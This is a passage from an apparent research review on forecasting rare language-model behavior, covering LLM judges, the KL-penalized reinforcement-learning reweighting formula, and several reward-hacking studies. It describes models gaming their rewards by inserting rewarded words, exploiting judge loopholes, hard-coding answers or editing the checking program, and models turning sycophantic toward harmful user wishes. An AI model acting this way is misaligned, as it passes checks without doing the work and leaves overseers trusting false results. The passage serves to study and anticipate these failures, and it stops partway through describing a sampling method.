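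The correction also can't make up for a judge that misses most harm. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a judge that evaluated customer-service agents and caught roughly a fifth of the known kinds of failure. On one data set the judge flagged nothing, so there was no number to scale up.

A second judge helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. If two judges each wrongly flag one in 10,000 harmless outputs and their errors are independent, both will flag the same harmless output only once in 100 million. But if the second judge repeated a quarter of the first one's false flags (about the rate at which GPT-5.6 Sol flagged borderline answers), then for a behavior that occurs once in a million outputs, 96% of the outputs flagged by both would be harmless. Judges can also miss the same harm. *Jev-as-a-Reward* describes ten harmful answers that its own judge had confidently passed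 as safe. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 each caught only one of them, the same one.

Human review removes false flags more reliably. A million samples with f = 0.0001 produce about a hundred false flags, which people can read in a day, but f = 0.01 would produce 10,000. In importance sampling, reviewers should start with the flagged outputs that have the largest weights, because a single false flag among them can outweigh all the real cases combined. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) recommends checking the judge on a subsample drawn by the same weighted procedure as the main sample, and applying the same weights to its errors. Error rates measured on a convenient set of examples can be wrong for the outputs that most affect the estimate.

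People can also disagree about what counts as harmful, but a judge's labels can be checked carefully. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge every response, GPT-4o rejudge 250 of them, and a person label 185 without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge and the person agreed closely on which answers were unsafe, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). A check of this size supports estimates of common behavior, but it is too small to reliably detect a judging error that occurs once in 10,000 answers.

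Verifiable events don't need a judge. A program can check whether an agent deleted a file or whether a text contains a given word, and a single run of the model gives its probability of choosing option A or B. For a base model, these are the only events whose rates a tester can currently confirm at one in a million or below. However, they are narrower than the harm they are meant to represent. In the same study, a simple word-matching detector labeled fewer than 1% of responses unsafe and missed most of the unsafe ones.

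## Why might a base model's tail shape its behavior after post-training?

Post-training starts from the base model's probabilities, so an assistant's rare behavior may be partly left over from the base model. A mathematical argument for this comes from reinforcement learning, which often includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. With that penalty, the optimal result is the starting model with each output's probability multiplied by a factor that depends only on the output's reward. If two outputs earn the same reward and one starts out a hundred times rarer than the other, it stays a hundred times rarer.

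### The reweighting formula

For a single prompt, let p₀(y) be the starting model's probability of output y, R(y) its reward, and q(y) its probability after training. Training tries to maximize

average reward under q − β × KL(q ‖ p₀).

Here KL is the same divergence as in importance sampling, and β sets the cost of departing from the starting model. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, derive the best q in a few steps, as does *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026):

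1. Write the objective as a sum over outputs: Σ q(y)R(y) − β Σ q(y) ln[q(y)/p₀(y)].
2. Add the term λ(Σ q(y) − 1), which forces the probabilities to add up to one.
3. Set the derivative with respect to each q(y) to zero: R(y) − β(ln[q(y)/p₀(y)] + 1) + λ = 0.
4. Rearrange: ln q(y) = ln p₀(y) + R(y)/β + a constant.

Exponentiating both sides gives

q*(y) = p₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. This has the same form as the tilted distribution for sampling rare texts, with the reward in place of the score and 1/β in place of the pressure b.

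Now suppose that every output showing some behavior earns Δ more reward than every output that doesn't. Z cancels when one group is divided by the other, which leaves

log-odds after training = log-odds before training + Δ/β.

The odds of a behavior with probability p are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are their natural logarithm. For a behavior that occurs once in a million outputs, raising the log-odds by 10 multiplies the odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and raises the probability to about 2%. Raising the log-odds by 14 multiplies the odds by about 1.2 million and raises the probability to about 55%. Yet a tester who sampled a hundred outputs before post-training would almost certainly see no cases of the behavior.

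Li and Liu use the term *tail reweighting* for cases in which training makes a starting model's rare behavior common. They warn that this is easy to mistake for a new ability because the average can jump suddenly. They distinguish it from cases in which the behavior depends on a chain of unlikely intermediate steps, or in which the starting model can't produce the behavior at all.

Typical values of β allow very large shifts. *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) used β = 0.05 and a reward of 1 for a correct answer. Taken at face value, this gives a shift of 20, which multiplies the odds by 485 million. The figure is only a rough guide because training programs average the penalty over tokens in different ways. But it suggests that if a behavior earns clearly more reward, its probability at the formula's end point is usually close to 1, and the practical question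 is whether training gets there.

Safety training gives harmful outputs less reward, so the same formula lowers their probability. A shift of −10 would reduce the 44% compliance rate of Maini and colleagues' base model to about one in 28,000. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that, under this kind of penalty, the optimal policy gives some probability to every action the starting model can take.

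### What an equal shift would preserve

Suppose two base models receive the same prompt and post-training. Model A shows a behavior once in 10,000 outputs and Model B once in a million. The table shows the effect of applying equal shifts to both.

| Shift in log-odds | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 1 in 1.5 million | 1 in 148 million |
| 0 (before training) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
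| +5 | 1.5% | 0.015% |
| +10 | 69% | 2.2% |
| +14 | 99% | 55% |

In every row, Model A's odds of harmful behavior are about a hundred times Model B's. The probabilities also differ by about a factor of a hundred as long as both are small. A thousand plain samples from either base model would probably include no harmful behavior, but a tail estimate could distinguish the two models.

An equal shift would affect the uniform and concentrated models described earlier very differently, even though both had an average harm rate of 1%. For this comparison, the concentrated model's ten bad prompts have a probability of 99.99% instead of 100%, because 100% would mean infinite odds, and its other prompts have a probability of one in a billion.

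| | Average before | Average after a shift of −5 | Average after a shift of +5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform model | 1% | 0.007% | 60% |
| Concentrated model | 1% | 0.99% | 1% |

Safety training with an equal shift nearly removes the uniform model's harmful outputs but hardly affects the concentrated model's, because odds of 10,000 to 1 in favor of a harmful output are still 67 to 1 after the shift. If training instead rewards the behavior, the uniform model becomes much worse. Both models have the same average before training, so that average can't predict either result, but the full set of elicitation probabilities can if the shift is equal.

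### Why the shifts may not be equal

The simple version of the formula assumes that all outputs showing the behavior earn the same reward. When they don't, the shift depends on an average of exp(R/β), which the best-rewarded outputs dominate. Suppose a behavior occurs once in a million outputs, and only one in a thousand of those cases earns a reward large enough for a shift of 14. The rest earn no more than ordinary outputs. The behavior's odds then rise about 1,200-fold, to 0.12%, and nearly all cases of it are now the highly rewarded ones. To forecast this, a tester would need the probability of the highly rewarded cases alone, which was one in a billion before post-training.

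Rewards also differ between prompts and between behaviors. With β = 0.05, an extra reward of only 0.23 for the rarer behavior cancels a hundredfold difference in odds (4.6 units of log-odds). The argument is therefore stronger for comparing two base models on the same prompt, where the same rewards apply, than for ranking prompts or behaviors within one model.

Reinforcement learning also usually starts from a model that has already been through supervised fine-tuning, so the base model's tail matters only to the extent that fine-tuning preserves it. Li and Liu describe supervised fine-tuning as reweighting too, but they define its "reward" as whatever would turn the base model's distribution into that of the examples. Since this definition fits any outcome, it can't be used to predict what fine-tuning will do. If the examples contain a behavior that the base model almost never produced,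 fine-tuning can make it common without relying on the base model's tail.

Finally, the formula describes where training would end, and developers may stop long before that. In the simplest case, gradient ascent on the average reward for a single yes-or-no choice, the log-odds change at a speed proportional to p(1 − p). The log-odds of a one-in-a-million behavior therefore start out changing 250,000 times more slowly than those of a behavior with a probability of 50%. The training time a rare behavior needs to become common is roughly inversely proportional to its starting probability, so Model B would need about a hundred times as much training as Model A. If training stops after the behavior has become common in Model A but before it has in Model B, the gap in odds will have grown far beyond a hundredfold. A behavior that never occurs during training also receives no reward.

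### Which habits does reinforcement learning amplify?

The cleanest tests use models with known pretraining data. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) trained models with 150 million and one billion parameters from scratch on mathematical text. Their training data included up to three collections of solved problems, two with solutions in distinct styles of code and one in prose. They then rewarded the models for correct answers to school-level word problems and tracked which style the models used.

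In every mixture, the models converged on one style, usually within the first pass through the training problems. This wasn't always the style they had used most at the start. One small model began with 62% of its answers in one code style and 28% in another, but ended up using the second almost exclusively. When the researchers doubled the amount of the first style in pretraining, the starting shares were similar, but the model settled on the first style. The second had been more accurate at the start, and the model's final accuracy was lower as a result. A billion-parameter model settled on prose, although prose had been its least common style and wasn't its most accurate.

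These results support the idea that reinforcement learning draws on what the model learned in pretraining, but they don't fit the formula well. When β is small and only correct answers earn a reward, the formula implies that each style's final share is proportional to its starting share times its accuracy. If the 62% style were right 10% of the time and the 28% style 20% of the time, they should end up about equally common, but one took over. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this kind of collapse to the goal of maximizing average reward, which the penalty counteracts but does not change. Consistent with that explanation, Zhao and colleagues found that a penalty ten times stronger preserved some answers in a second style.

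A starting advantage of 62% to 28% is also very small by the standards of tail estimation. It amounts to 0.8 units of log-odds, while a one-in-a-million behavior starts 13.8 units below an even chance. *Echo Chamber* shows that starting shares don't reliably predict which common habit will dominate, but it doesn't test whether a habit that starts a million times rarer could dominate.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues found a clearer case in which starting averages failed to predict the outcome. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve arithmetic puzzles by working forward, by working backward, or by choosing between the two at random. All three versions began at about 80% accuracy on short puzzles. After reinforcement learning on longer ones, accuracy leveled off at about 60% for the forward-only version and 50% for the backward-only version, but the mixed version reached at least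 95%. The same training had shifted it toward working forward on puzzles that suited this and toward working backward on the others. Neither strategy was rare at the start, so the experiment is better evidence for the value of knowing a model's full range of behavior than for the value of knowing its far tail.

### Were the promoted tokens already likely?

*Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang et al., 2026) compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions of it trained by reinforcement learning. The models answered problems from AIME, a high-school mathematics competition. At each token of the trained models' answers, the researchers compared the trained model's next-token probabilities with the base model's. The probabilities were nearly identical at more than 83% of positions for the version trained with a method called DAPO, and at more than 98% for the version called SimpleRL.

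At the positions that did change substantially, the trained model's most likely token had usually been plausible under the base model. Under DAPO, only about 5% of these tokens had a base-model probability below 1%, and under SimpleRL almost none did. DAPO doesn't penalize divergence from the base model, so the pattern doesn't depend on such a penalty. A version trained by supervised fine-tuning changed at many more positions.

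Meng and colleagues had the base model write answers but took the token from SimpleRL, the trained model, wherever the two differed strongly. Replacing about 38 tokens per answer, fewer than 4% of the total, raised accuracy from 8% to 25%, which is SimpleRL's own level.

An answer can be unlikely even when each of its tokens is likely. If an answer depends on ten choices to which the base model gave a probability of 5% each, the chance of making all ten is about one in ten trillion. Many different answers may lead to the same result, so the result could be far more common. Still, training can make a very rare behavior common without promoting any token that was very unlikely. The token-level results therefore don't set a lower limit on a behavior's probability before training, but they do suggest that a base model's tail contains many behaviors that a few plausible changes could bring out.

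### How rare is too rare?

The most direct way to test the effect of starting probabilities is to change them. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for producing a film quotation about life and a box of chocolates. They started from three versions of each model: unmodified, fine-tuned to produce the quotation more often, and fine-tuned to avoid it. They estimated each probability from 10,000 samples. The last column gives the change in log-odds calculated from these probabilities.

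| Model | Starting form | Before | After | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | Unmodified | 3.52% | 99.9% | 10.2 |
| Qwen2-7B | Quotation added | 28.75% | 99.6% | 6.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Unmodified | 0.48% | 10.0% | 3.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Quotation added | 14.04% | 98.7% | 6.1 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | Unmodified | 0.31% | 0.71% | 0.8 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | Quotation added | 7.96% | 92.5% | 5.0 |

Qwen3-8B rose from 42.8% to 100% with the quotation added, but stayed at 0% without it. All the models that had learned to avoid the quotation also stayed at 0%. The same model succeeded or failed depending on how likely the quotation was at the start.

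The shifts were far from equal, though. The unmodified Qwen3-1.7B was 1.5 times as likely as Qwen2-1.5B to produce the quotation before training and 14 times as likely afterward. We would expect the gap to widen if training stopped before the slower model caught up. The models also differ in other ways, so the starting probability may not explain the whole difference.

When Clay and colleagues gave partial credit for text that resembled the quotation, Qwen3-1.7B reached nearly 50% instead of 10%. On a competition problem that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 4% of the time, rewarding the right final answer raised the rate to 10%, while rewarding intermediate steps raised it to 92%. If a reward gives partial credit, a tester should also estimate the probability of milder or incomplete forms of a behavior, because the complete form may be too rare to find even though training can reach it step by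 step.

### The base-model barrier

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, give a theoretical account of why rare successes take so long to learn. They study a simplified language model in which only the last layer learns and each prompt has one correct answer. If the base model gives that answer with probability α, the number of reward checks needed to reach a probability of 1 − ε is roughly

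(1/α + 1/ε) / γ²,

where γ measures how clearly the model's features separate right tokens from wrong ones. The cost grows with 1/α, as in the simple gradient calculation.

Over a whole set of prompts, the amount of post-training needed depends on the *Likelihood Quantile*. If prompts are ranked from the least to the most likely to be answered correctly, this is the base model's probability of a correct answer on the prompt a fraction ε of the way up the ranking, where ε is the target error rate. Suppose one base model has a 50% chance of success on every prompt, and another nearly always succeeds on half the prompts and has a one-in-a-billion chance on the rest. Both average about 50%. But for an error target of 10%, the quantile term, which is one divided by this probability, is 2 for the first model and a billion for the second. The lower tail therefore matters more than the average for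 learning new skills.

If the base model is no more likely than random guessing to produce an answer, the number of attempts needed to find it can grow exponentially with its length. With ten possible tokens at each step, a 20-token answer has 10²⁰ possibilities. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that, in the worst case, no method with the same access can do much better when the reward scores only complete answers. If the reward confirms each correct token, the search takes on the order of 10 × 20 = 200 checks. They also tested Qwen3-8B and its base model on mathematics problems. Post-training improved the quantile for larger values of ε, but on the hardest problems the quantile was zero for both models.

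### Counting successes before training

If a behavior has to occur during training to be reinforced, a forecaster can calculate how often to expect it. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) did this in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, using small models trained from scratch on nine million puzzle games. In these games, a key usually opens a chest, but sometimes the lock has changed and only a hammer works. After two failed attempts with the key, the hammer is the better choice. The researchers varied how often the pretraining games showed this switch to the hammer, from once in 23 such decisions to once in 23,000.

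Their training method, GRPO, compares several attempts at the same problem, so the model can learn the switch from a group of attempts only if at least one of them makes the switch and wins. They used the base model's exact probabilities to calculate how many such groups to expect in each run. Across 400 runs, the chance of learning the switch was 10% with about 10 expected groups, 50% with 35, and 90% with 80. When the switch had appeared in at most one in 232 decisions in the pretraining games, none of the 90 runs of the usual length learned it. At the one-in-232 level, 15 of 20 runs learned it with four to eight times as much training, almost exactly the predicted number.

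The threshold changed with the training settings and the size of the model, so it won't always be 35, but the number gives a useful sense of scale. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning run with over 100 million attempts. A behavior that occurred once in a million attempts would appear about a hundred times in such a run, if it were possible on every task. A developer who had tested the starting model with 10,000 samples would probably never have seen it.

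When a behavior is rare on every problem, the expected number of successful groups is roughly the number of attempts times the average rate. The average could then be enough for the forecast, but only if the tester could measure a rate as low as one in a million, which is itself a tail estimate. When some problems elicit the behavior often, the average is not enough, because models with the same average can have successes in many groups or, like the concentrated model, in only a few.

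The puzzle models also learned more broadly than a prompt-by-prompt formula would predict. Of 210 runs, 53 produced a model that switched tools on all nine kinds of obstacle, 138 produced one that learned to switch on none, and only 19 produced one that learned to switch on some. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one kind of obstacle, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. The base model's probability on that obstacle would have been a poor predictor of this change, which depended on how often the general habit of switching succeeded across all the problems.

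### Base-model samples and later gains

In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) made a similar comparison with three pretrained models of one to two billion parameters. The task combined two operations on five-digit strings: moving the first digit to the end, and adding three to the first digit. Qu used supervised fine-tuning to make six versions of each model with different amounts of practice, then sampled 64 answers to each of 150 test problems before applying the same reinforcement learning to every version.

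All nine model versions that gave at least one correct answer before training improved. Of the nine that gave none, eight didn't improve at all, even though some could perform each operation perfectly on its own. The exception was a version of Gemma-3-1B, which rose from 0% to 48%. Its logs later showed that before training it had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 tries. If it solved each of the six only once, its success rate was about one in 21,000. At that rate, we would expect 0.45 successes in the 9,600 test samples, so it is unsurprising that plain sampling missed the small success rate that reinforcement learning then amplified.

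Supervised examples could also create the starting point that reinforcement learning needed. Versions of the model that had practiced only the first operation never succeeded, and 100 examples of combined problems didn't change that. With 300 examples, they succeeded 0.1% to 0.5% of the time, and reinforcement learning then raised this to between 17% and 40%. A forecast based on the original base model would have missed the effect of those 300 examples.

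Ranking the nine versions that had some success by their average success rate put two of the 36 pairs in the wrong order for accuracy after training. Ranking them by the share of problems solved at least once in 64 tries put one pair in the wrong order. A difference of one pair is far too small to show that either measure is the better predictor.

### What carries over to harm?

In these experiments, training deliberately rewards correct answers, writing styles and a film quotation. Training usually rewards harmful behavior only by accident, for example when a flawed test accepts a cheat. Reward-hacking experiments study this situation, and the argument applies most directly there because training samples the tasks repeatedly and rewards the behavior when it appears.

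If the reward ignores a harm, the formula predicts little direct change in how likely that harm is, so the starting model's tail should mostly survive. *MiRL* (2026), a study of agents that work in a computer terminal, provides some indirect evidence for this. It measured four kinds of misbehavior in 20 situations each and found that training that rewarded only the final outcome didn't consistently make the misbehavior rarer. However, the samples were small, and the misbehaviors were more like mistakes in doing the work than dangerous acts.

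Safety training can't penalize a harmful output that never appears during training. In the puzzle experiments, when the switch was too rare to learn, reinforcement learning removed only a quarter to a half of its probability. That is a shift of −0.3 to −0.7 in natural log units, which would barely change a hundredfold difference between two models. Training can also fail to correct harmful answers that are almost certain, because GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every attempt earns the same reward. On a prompt with a 99.99% chance of a harmful answer, all eight attempts in a group would be harmful 99.9% of the time.

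However, safety training can reduce harms that never appear in its samples if the model learns a general habit of refusing, just as the puzzle models learned a general habit of switching. Such a habit may suppress harmful behavior much more on some prompts than on others. A forecast from the base model is more reliable when these differences in suppression are small compared with the differences between prompts before training. Suppose the starting log-odds vary across prompts with a standard deviation of 3, and the shifts from training vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between log-odds before and after training is 0.95. If we swap the two standard deviations, it falls to 0.32. A tester could check which case is closer to the truth by estimating the probability of the same harmful behavior on the same prompts before and after post-training.

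## Do rare exploits seen before reinforcement learning predict reward hacking after it?

Reward hacking is the closest thing to a direct test of whether rare behavior before training predicts common behavior after it. An exploit can go from fewer than 1% of a model's answers to most of them after a few hundred training steps, and a program can often check for it. But nearly all the experiments start with models that have already had some post-training, so they test whether rare behavior predicts the effects of further reinforcement learning, which is only the last part of turning a base model into an assistant.

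### Do rarer exploits take longer to spread?

The simplest experiment is to plant an exploit and vary how rare it is. In Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), Jessica Li trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a post-trained model, to write stories about an ancient forest. The reward favored stories containing a particular word, which the prompt never mentioned. Li tested each word in a separate run of 100 steps, with 128 stories per step.

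| Rewarded word | Share of stories before training | Steps until half the stories contained it |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |

The order exactly matches the starting rates. Above about 1%, each doubling of the starting rate reduced the number of steps needed by three to five. The lowest rates are much less certain. All six percentages match counts out of 640 stories, which would mean three stories with "ocean", two with "copper" and one with "Tuesday". One case in 640 is compatible with a true rate from 0.004% to 0.9%, so "Tuesday" may have been far rarer than "copper", which could explain why it took so much longer.

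Prime Intellect concludes that no hack is too rare to become common during training and that rarity only delays it. The experiment didn't test words rare enough to support this. A run produced 12,800 stories, so a word with a starting rate of 0.16% would appear in about 20 of them without any learning. A one-in-a-million word would have had a 1.3% chance of appearing even once, and training can't reinforce a word that never appears.

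Li also compared five versions of a task that had the same exploit but scored the rest of the task differently. The rewarded word was now "silver", and the model had to write a short text that met a list of conditions, such as using no commas. The prompts were identical in all five versions, so "silver" should have been equally common at the start. Yet it took between 38 and 77 steps to appear in half the texts. It spread fastest when the model earned the ordinary part of the reward only by meeting every condition at once, which it almost never did, and slowest when the model could improve gradually on seven conditions. Li argues that the two parts of the reward compete, so the hidden word matters most when the model can't make progress on the task itself.

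### An exploit also has to earn a reward

Every planted word in Li's forest stories earned its reward whenever it appeared. Flaws in a real judge are less dependable. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a model to solve mathematics problems with a language-model judge as the only source of reward. Such judges sometimes accept an answer that consists of a single opening bracket, or of the words "Thought process:" and nothing else. For each of 14 patterns of this kind, they calculated the *exposure*, which is the number of rewarded exploits to expect in the first training step:

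exposure = N × p × a.

Here N is the number of responses per step (256), p is the share of the starting model's responses that show the pattern, and a is the share of those that the judge accepts. A pattern that appears in 2% of responses and that the judge accepts 60% of the time has an exposure of about 3.1. One that appears in 1% and that the judge accepts 90% of the time has an exposure of about 2.3, so the first pattern should become common sooner even though the judge accepts a larger share of the second.

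The starting model was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which is post-trained. It hardly ever produced any of the patterns, so Lyu and colleagues first fine-tuned it on correct solutions mixed with exploits. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and these shares rotated among the patterns across versions of the model. In 12 of the 33 runs that followed, at least one exploit's share of the test answers rose by at least five percentage points and stayed there. The pattern with the highest exposure was the first to do so in all 12 runs. Predictions based on the judge's acceptance rate alone were right in six of those runs, and predictions based on the starting rate alone were right in two.

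The design partly explains the starting rate's low result of two out of 12. Four or five patterns shared the highest dose in each version of the model, so the starting rate could do little to separate them. When the task was instead to predict which patterns would take off at all, the starting rate had an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.94 for the acceptance rate and 0.97 for exposure.

Six more runs used only two exploits at a time, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. Lyu and colleagues chose pairs for which exposure and one of the simpler predictors gave different predictions, and recorded the predictions before training. Exposure gave the correct prediction in all six runs, while the acceptance rate was wrong in four and the starting rate was wrong in the other two.

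Exposure is less useful for predicting which exploit dominates at the end of training. In three of these six runs, the second exploit took off 10 to 130 steps after the first and had replaced it by step 300. The judge accepted the second exploit more often, and this advantage became decisive once the first appeared in most responses. The reweighting formula predicts something similar, because differences in reward eventually outweigh differences in starting probability. A forecast made before training could therefore identify the first exploit correctly but miss the one that dominates the finished model.

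The model without planted exploits is the closest these experiments come to testing the tail. Of its 174,760 responses, 19 showed one of the 14 patterns, or about one in 9,200. Even if the judge had accepted all 19, the exposure would have been below 0.03 rewarded responses per step, and no pattern took off within 300 steps. In other runs, the patterns that took off had first collected between 234 and 804 rewarded responses. At 0.03 per step, collecting 234 would take about 7,800 steps, or somewhat fewer as the exploit became more common. We therefore can't tell from this null result whether exploits this rare would take off in a much longer run.

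### When the training recipe changes

A developer usually has one starting model and several possible ways to train it. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) studied this choice with 325 reinforcement learning runs under 33 training recipes. Each recipe specifies the starting model, problem order, number of attempts per problem, learning rate and similar settings. The models were Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B, apparently the post-trained releases, since the researchers switched off a thinking mode.

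Each task was a programming problem with one of two loopholes. In the first, the model could write the test function that the training program used to grade its solution. In the second, it could pass by hard-coding the answers to the examples in the prompt. The *onset* of hacking was the first training step in which at least half of the attempts were hacks.

The starting rate of hacking didn't determine its onset during training. In one comparison, the model that hacked more often before training took longer to reach the halfway point. The same starting model also reached it at very different times under different training recipes, and the timing varied even between repeated runs of one recipe.

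Deng and colleagues cite Li's forest stories as evidence that the starting rate is informative, and the two results are compatible. Li compared exploits of different rarity in one model under one recipe, so little else could affect the timing. Deng and colleagues changed the recipe and the model, and those changes can outweigh a difference in starting rate. Li found a smaller effect of this kind with "silver", where the scoring alone made a twofold difference in timing.

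To forecast the onset, Deng and colleagues built a simulator that tracks how likely each kind of answer is on each problem, without running the language model itself:

1. Sample attempts from the starting model, and estimate the probability of a correct solution, a hack or anything else for every problem.
2. Follow the recipe's schedule, and draw simulated attempts at the next batch of problems from these probabilities.
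3. Update the probabilities for all problems, so that a rewarded hack on one can make hacks more likely on others.
4. Repeat until the end of the run and record the onset, then start again to get a range of possible onsets.

In its simplest form, the update in the third step is

new shift = old shift + η × (A × old shift + b).

The shift is how much the log-odds of a hack relative to an answer that is neither a hack nor correct have changed since the start. η is the learning rate, and A and b depend on the simulated attempts in the batch. Correct solutions have their own shift, which follows the same rule.

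The researchers fitted the simulator to ten real runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to forecast the onset for eight recipes for the larger one. Its median onset was off by 11.3% on average, and the rank correlation between forecast and actual onsets was 0.85. Estimates from five real runs of each target recipe did worse, with an average error of 23.5% and a rank correlation of 0.67, because the onset varies widely from run to run. One recipe had zero error under both methods, probably because its runs never reached the halfway point and the last step was recorded as their onset. Without that recipe, the simulator's average error is 12.9%.

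These results can't show that the recipe matters more than the starting rate in general. All eight recipes began with the same model, so their average starting rate was identical and couldn't have ranked them. The simulator also relies heavily on starting rates, though it uses the rates for individual problems instead of the average. For the first loophole, Deng and colleagues estimated these rates from 1,024 attempts at each of 992 problems, or about a million in all.

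With the second loophole, most solutions that passed only the examples were ordinary mistakes at first. Outright hard-coding was much rarer, but it came to dominate. It therefore matters which form of an exploit a tester counts, because a starting rate that combined the two would mostly have measured ordinary mistakes, which didn't spread.

Four problem orderings chosen with the simulator's help delayed the onset of hacking in real training by an average of 96.6% compared with four standard orderings. However, the simulator only works if hacking has already taken over in earlier runs on the same problems and a program can recognize the hack, so it can't predict an exploit that nobody has seen.

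### Starting rates too low to count

Models that almost never hack before reinforcement learning can differ greatly from one another after it. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle in one file and the program that checks the answer in another. A model could solve the puzzle or alter either file so that the check passed. Of the eight starting models, which they describe as instruction-tuned, only two learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone.

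They then fine-tuned the others on 15,599 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, about 1.2% of which happened to be cheats. All of these models still began reinforcement learning with a hacking rate near zero. The rate later peaked at 80% to 90% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, but stayed near zero for Llama3.1-8B. In a separate test with three smaller models, raising the share of cheating examples from 5% to 10% or 20% made hacking start sooner. The rates just before reinforcement learning may therefore have differed in ways that were useful for prediction but too small to see. Khalifa and colleagues didn't estimate rates that low.

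In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (April 2026), Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens looked for such a signal and did not find one. They trained 11 instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters to please simulated users. Some of these users wanted encouragement for a harmful habit or agreement with their political views. A judge scored each response from 1 to 10 for how far it gave in, and the study measured harm as the difference in average score between these users and more cautious ones.

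After training, larger models were less harmful as therapy chatbots (rank correlation between model size and harm of −0.84) but more harmful as general advisers (+0.81) and in political conversations (+0.72). Before training, Qwen1.5-Chat models with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters all had a gap of zero in the therapy setting. Of these, only the 4-billion-parameter model later became more harmful than the two smallest models in its family.

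Eshuijs and colleagues also took 100 responses from each untrained model and concluded that these couldn't reveal which models were at risk. Their evidence is less direct than this suggests, because they correlated the starting gap with model size and not with later harm. Still, the published figures limit what the missing correlation could be. If two measures have correlations r₁ and r₂ with model size, their correlation with each other must lie within

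r₁r₂ ± √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)).

The starting gap was a poor guide to later harm for general advice and political conversations, and may or may not have been useful for therapy. For general advice, the gap had a correlation of −0.49 with size, so its correlation with later harm can't have been above about 0.1. For political conversations, the correlation with later harm can't have been above about 0.3. For therapy, the gap had a correlation of −0.54 with size, and its correlation with later harm could be anywhere from 0 to 0.9.

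Rare harmful responses may still have mattered, because 100 harmless responses exclude only rates above about 3%. Each training run produced 3,000 responses, half of them to the suggestible users. A harmful response with a probability of 0.5% would be expected seven or eight times among those 1,500, and training could reinforce it each time, yet 100 samples would miss it 61% of the time. Averaging the scores also hides rare cases, since one score of 10 among 99 scores of 1 raises the average by only 0.09.

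The other measure, *surprisal*, doesn't have this limit. Eshuijs and colleagues collected harmful and safe responses from all the training runs and calculated how improbable each one was under every untrained model. For each text they used the perplexity, which is the exponential of the average negative log probability per token, and for each model they computed

relative surprise = ln(mean perplexity of harmful responses / mean perplexity of safe responses).

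This measure covers the tail because it works even for responses that a model would almost never write. More capable models within a family generally assigned lower probabilities to harmful responses, but they did so both in settings where larger models later became safer and in settings where they became more harmful, so the measure failed to anticipate the reversal. Again, the researchers didn't directly correlate the measure with later harm. Its correlations with model size were between 0.00 and 0.13, so its correlation with harm could still be about −0.6 in each setting.

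Surprisal is also a crude substitute for an elicitation probability. Because it averages over tokens, a small difference in surprisal can mean a very large difference in the probability of the whole response. For example, making each token 10% more likely makes a 200-token response about 190 million times more likely. The test also used texts written largely by other models, while an elicitation probability depends mostly on the wordings the model itself is most likely to produce.

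In the same study, Eshuijs and colleagues ran a rare experiment with base models. They trained the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Qwen1.5-7B in the therapy setting, and both became about as harmful as the smallest chat models. The chat versions of these two models showed little or no harm after the same training. Safety training had evidently changed which behaviors reinforcement learning could lead to, so a forecast for the chat versions would have needed to account for safety training.

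The table shows how rare an exploit each of these studies could detect before reinforcement learning. The last column uses the rule of three to give an upper bound on the exploit rate when a test finds no exploits.

| Study | Responses sampled before reinforcement learning | Rate still possible after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| Eshuijs and colleagues | 100 | 3% |
| Prime Intellect, forest stories | Apparently 640 | 0.5% |
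| Deng and colleagues, one problem | 1,024 | 0.3% |
| Lyu and colleagues, exploits planted | 4,000 | 0.08% |
| Lyu and colleagues, no exploits planted | 174,760 | 0.002% |

### Reasoning interpolation

Importance sampling could in principle measure much lower rates. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, tested a version designed for models that reason before they answer. It assumes that such a model will usually think about an exploit before using one, so the method looks for natural-sounding reasoning that leads to exploits:

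1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on programming problems followed directly by exploits, with no reasoning in between. This copy is the donor.
2. Let the donor reason and answer as usual, and keep the reasoning that ended in an exploit. About 34% of its attempts did.
3. Give the original model the first few words of this reasoning as if it had written them, and let it finish.
4. Estimate the exploit rate by importance sampling, with weights calculated from the opening words alone.

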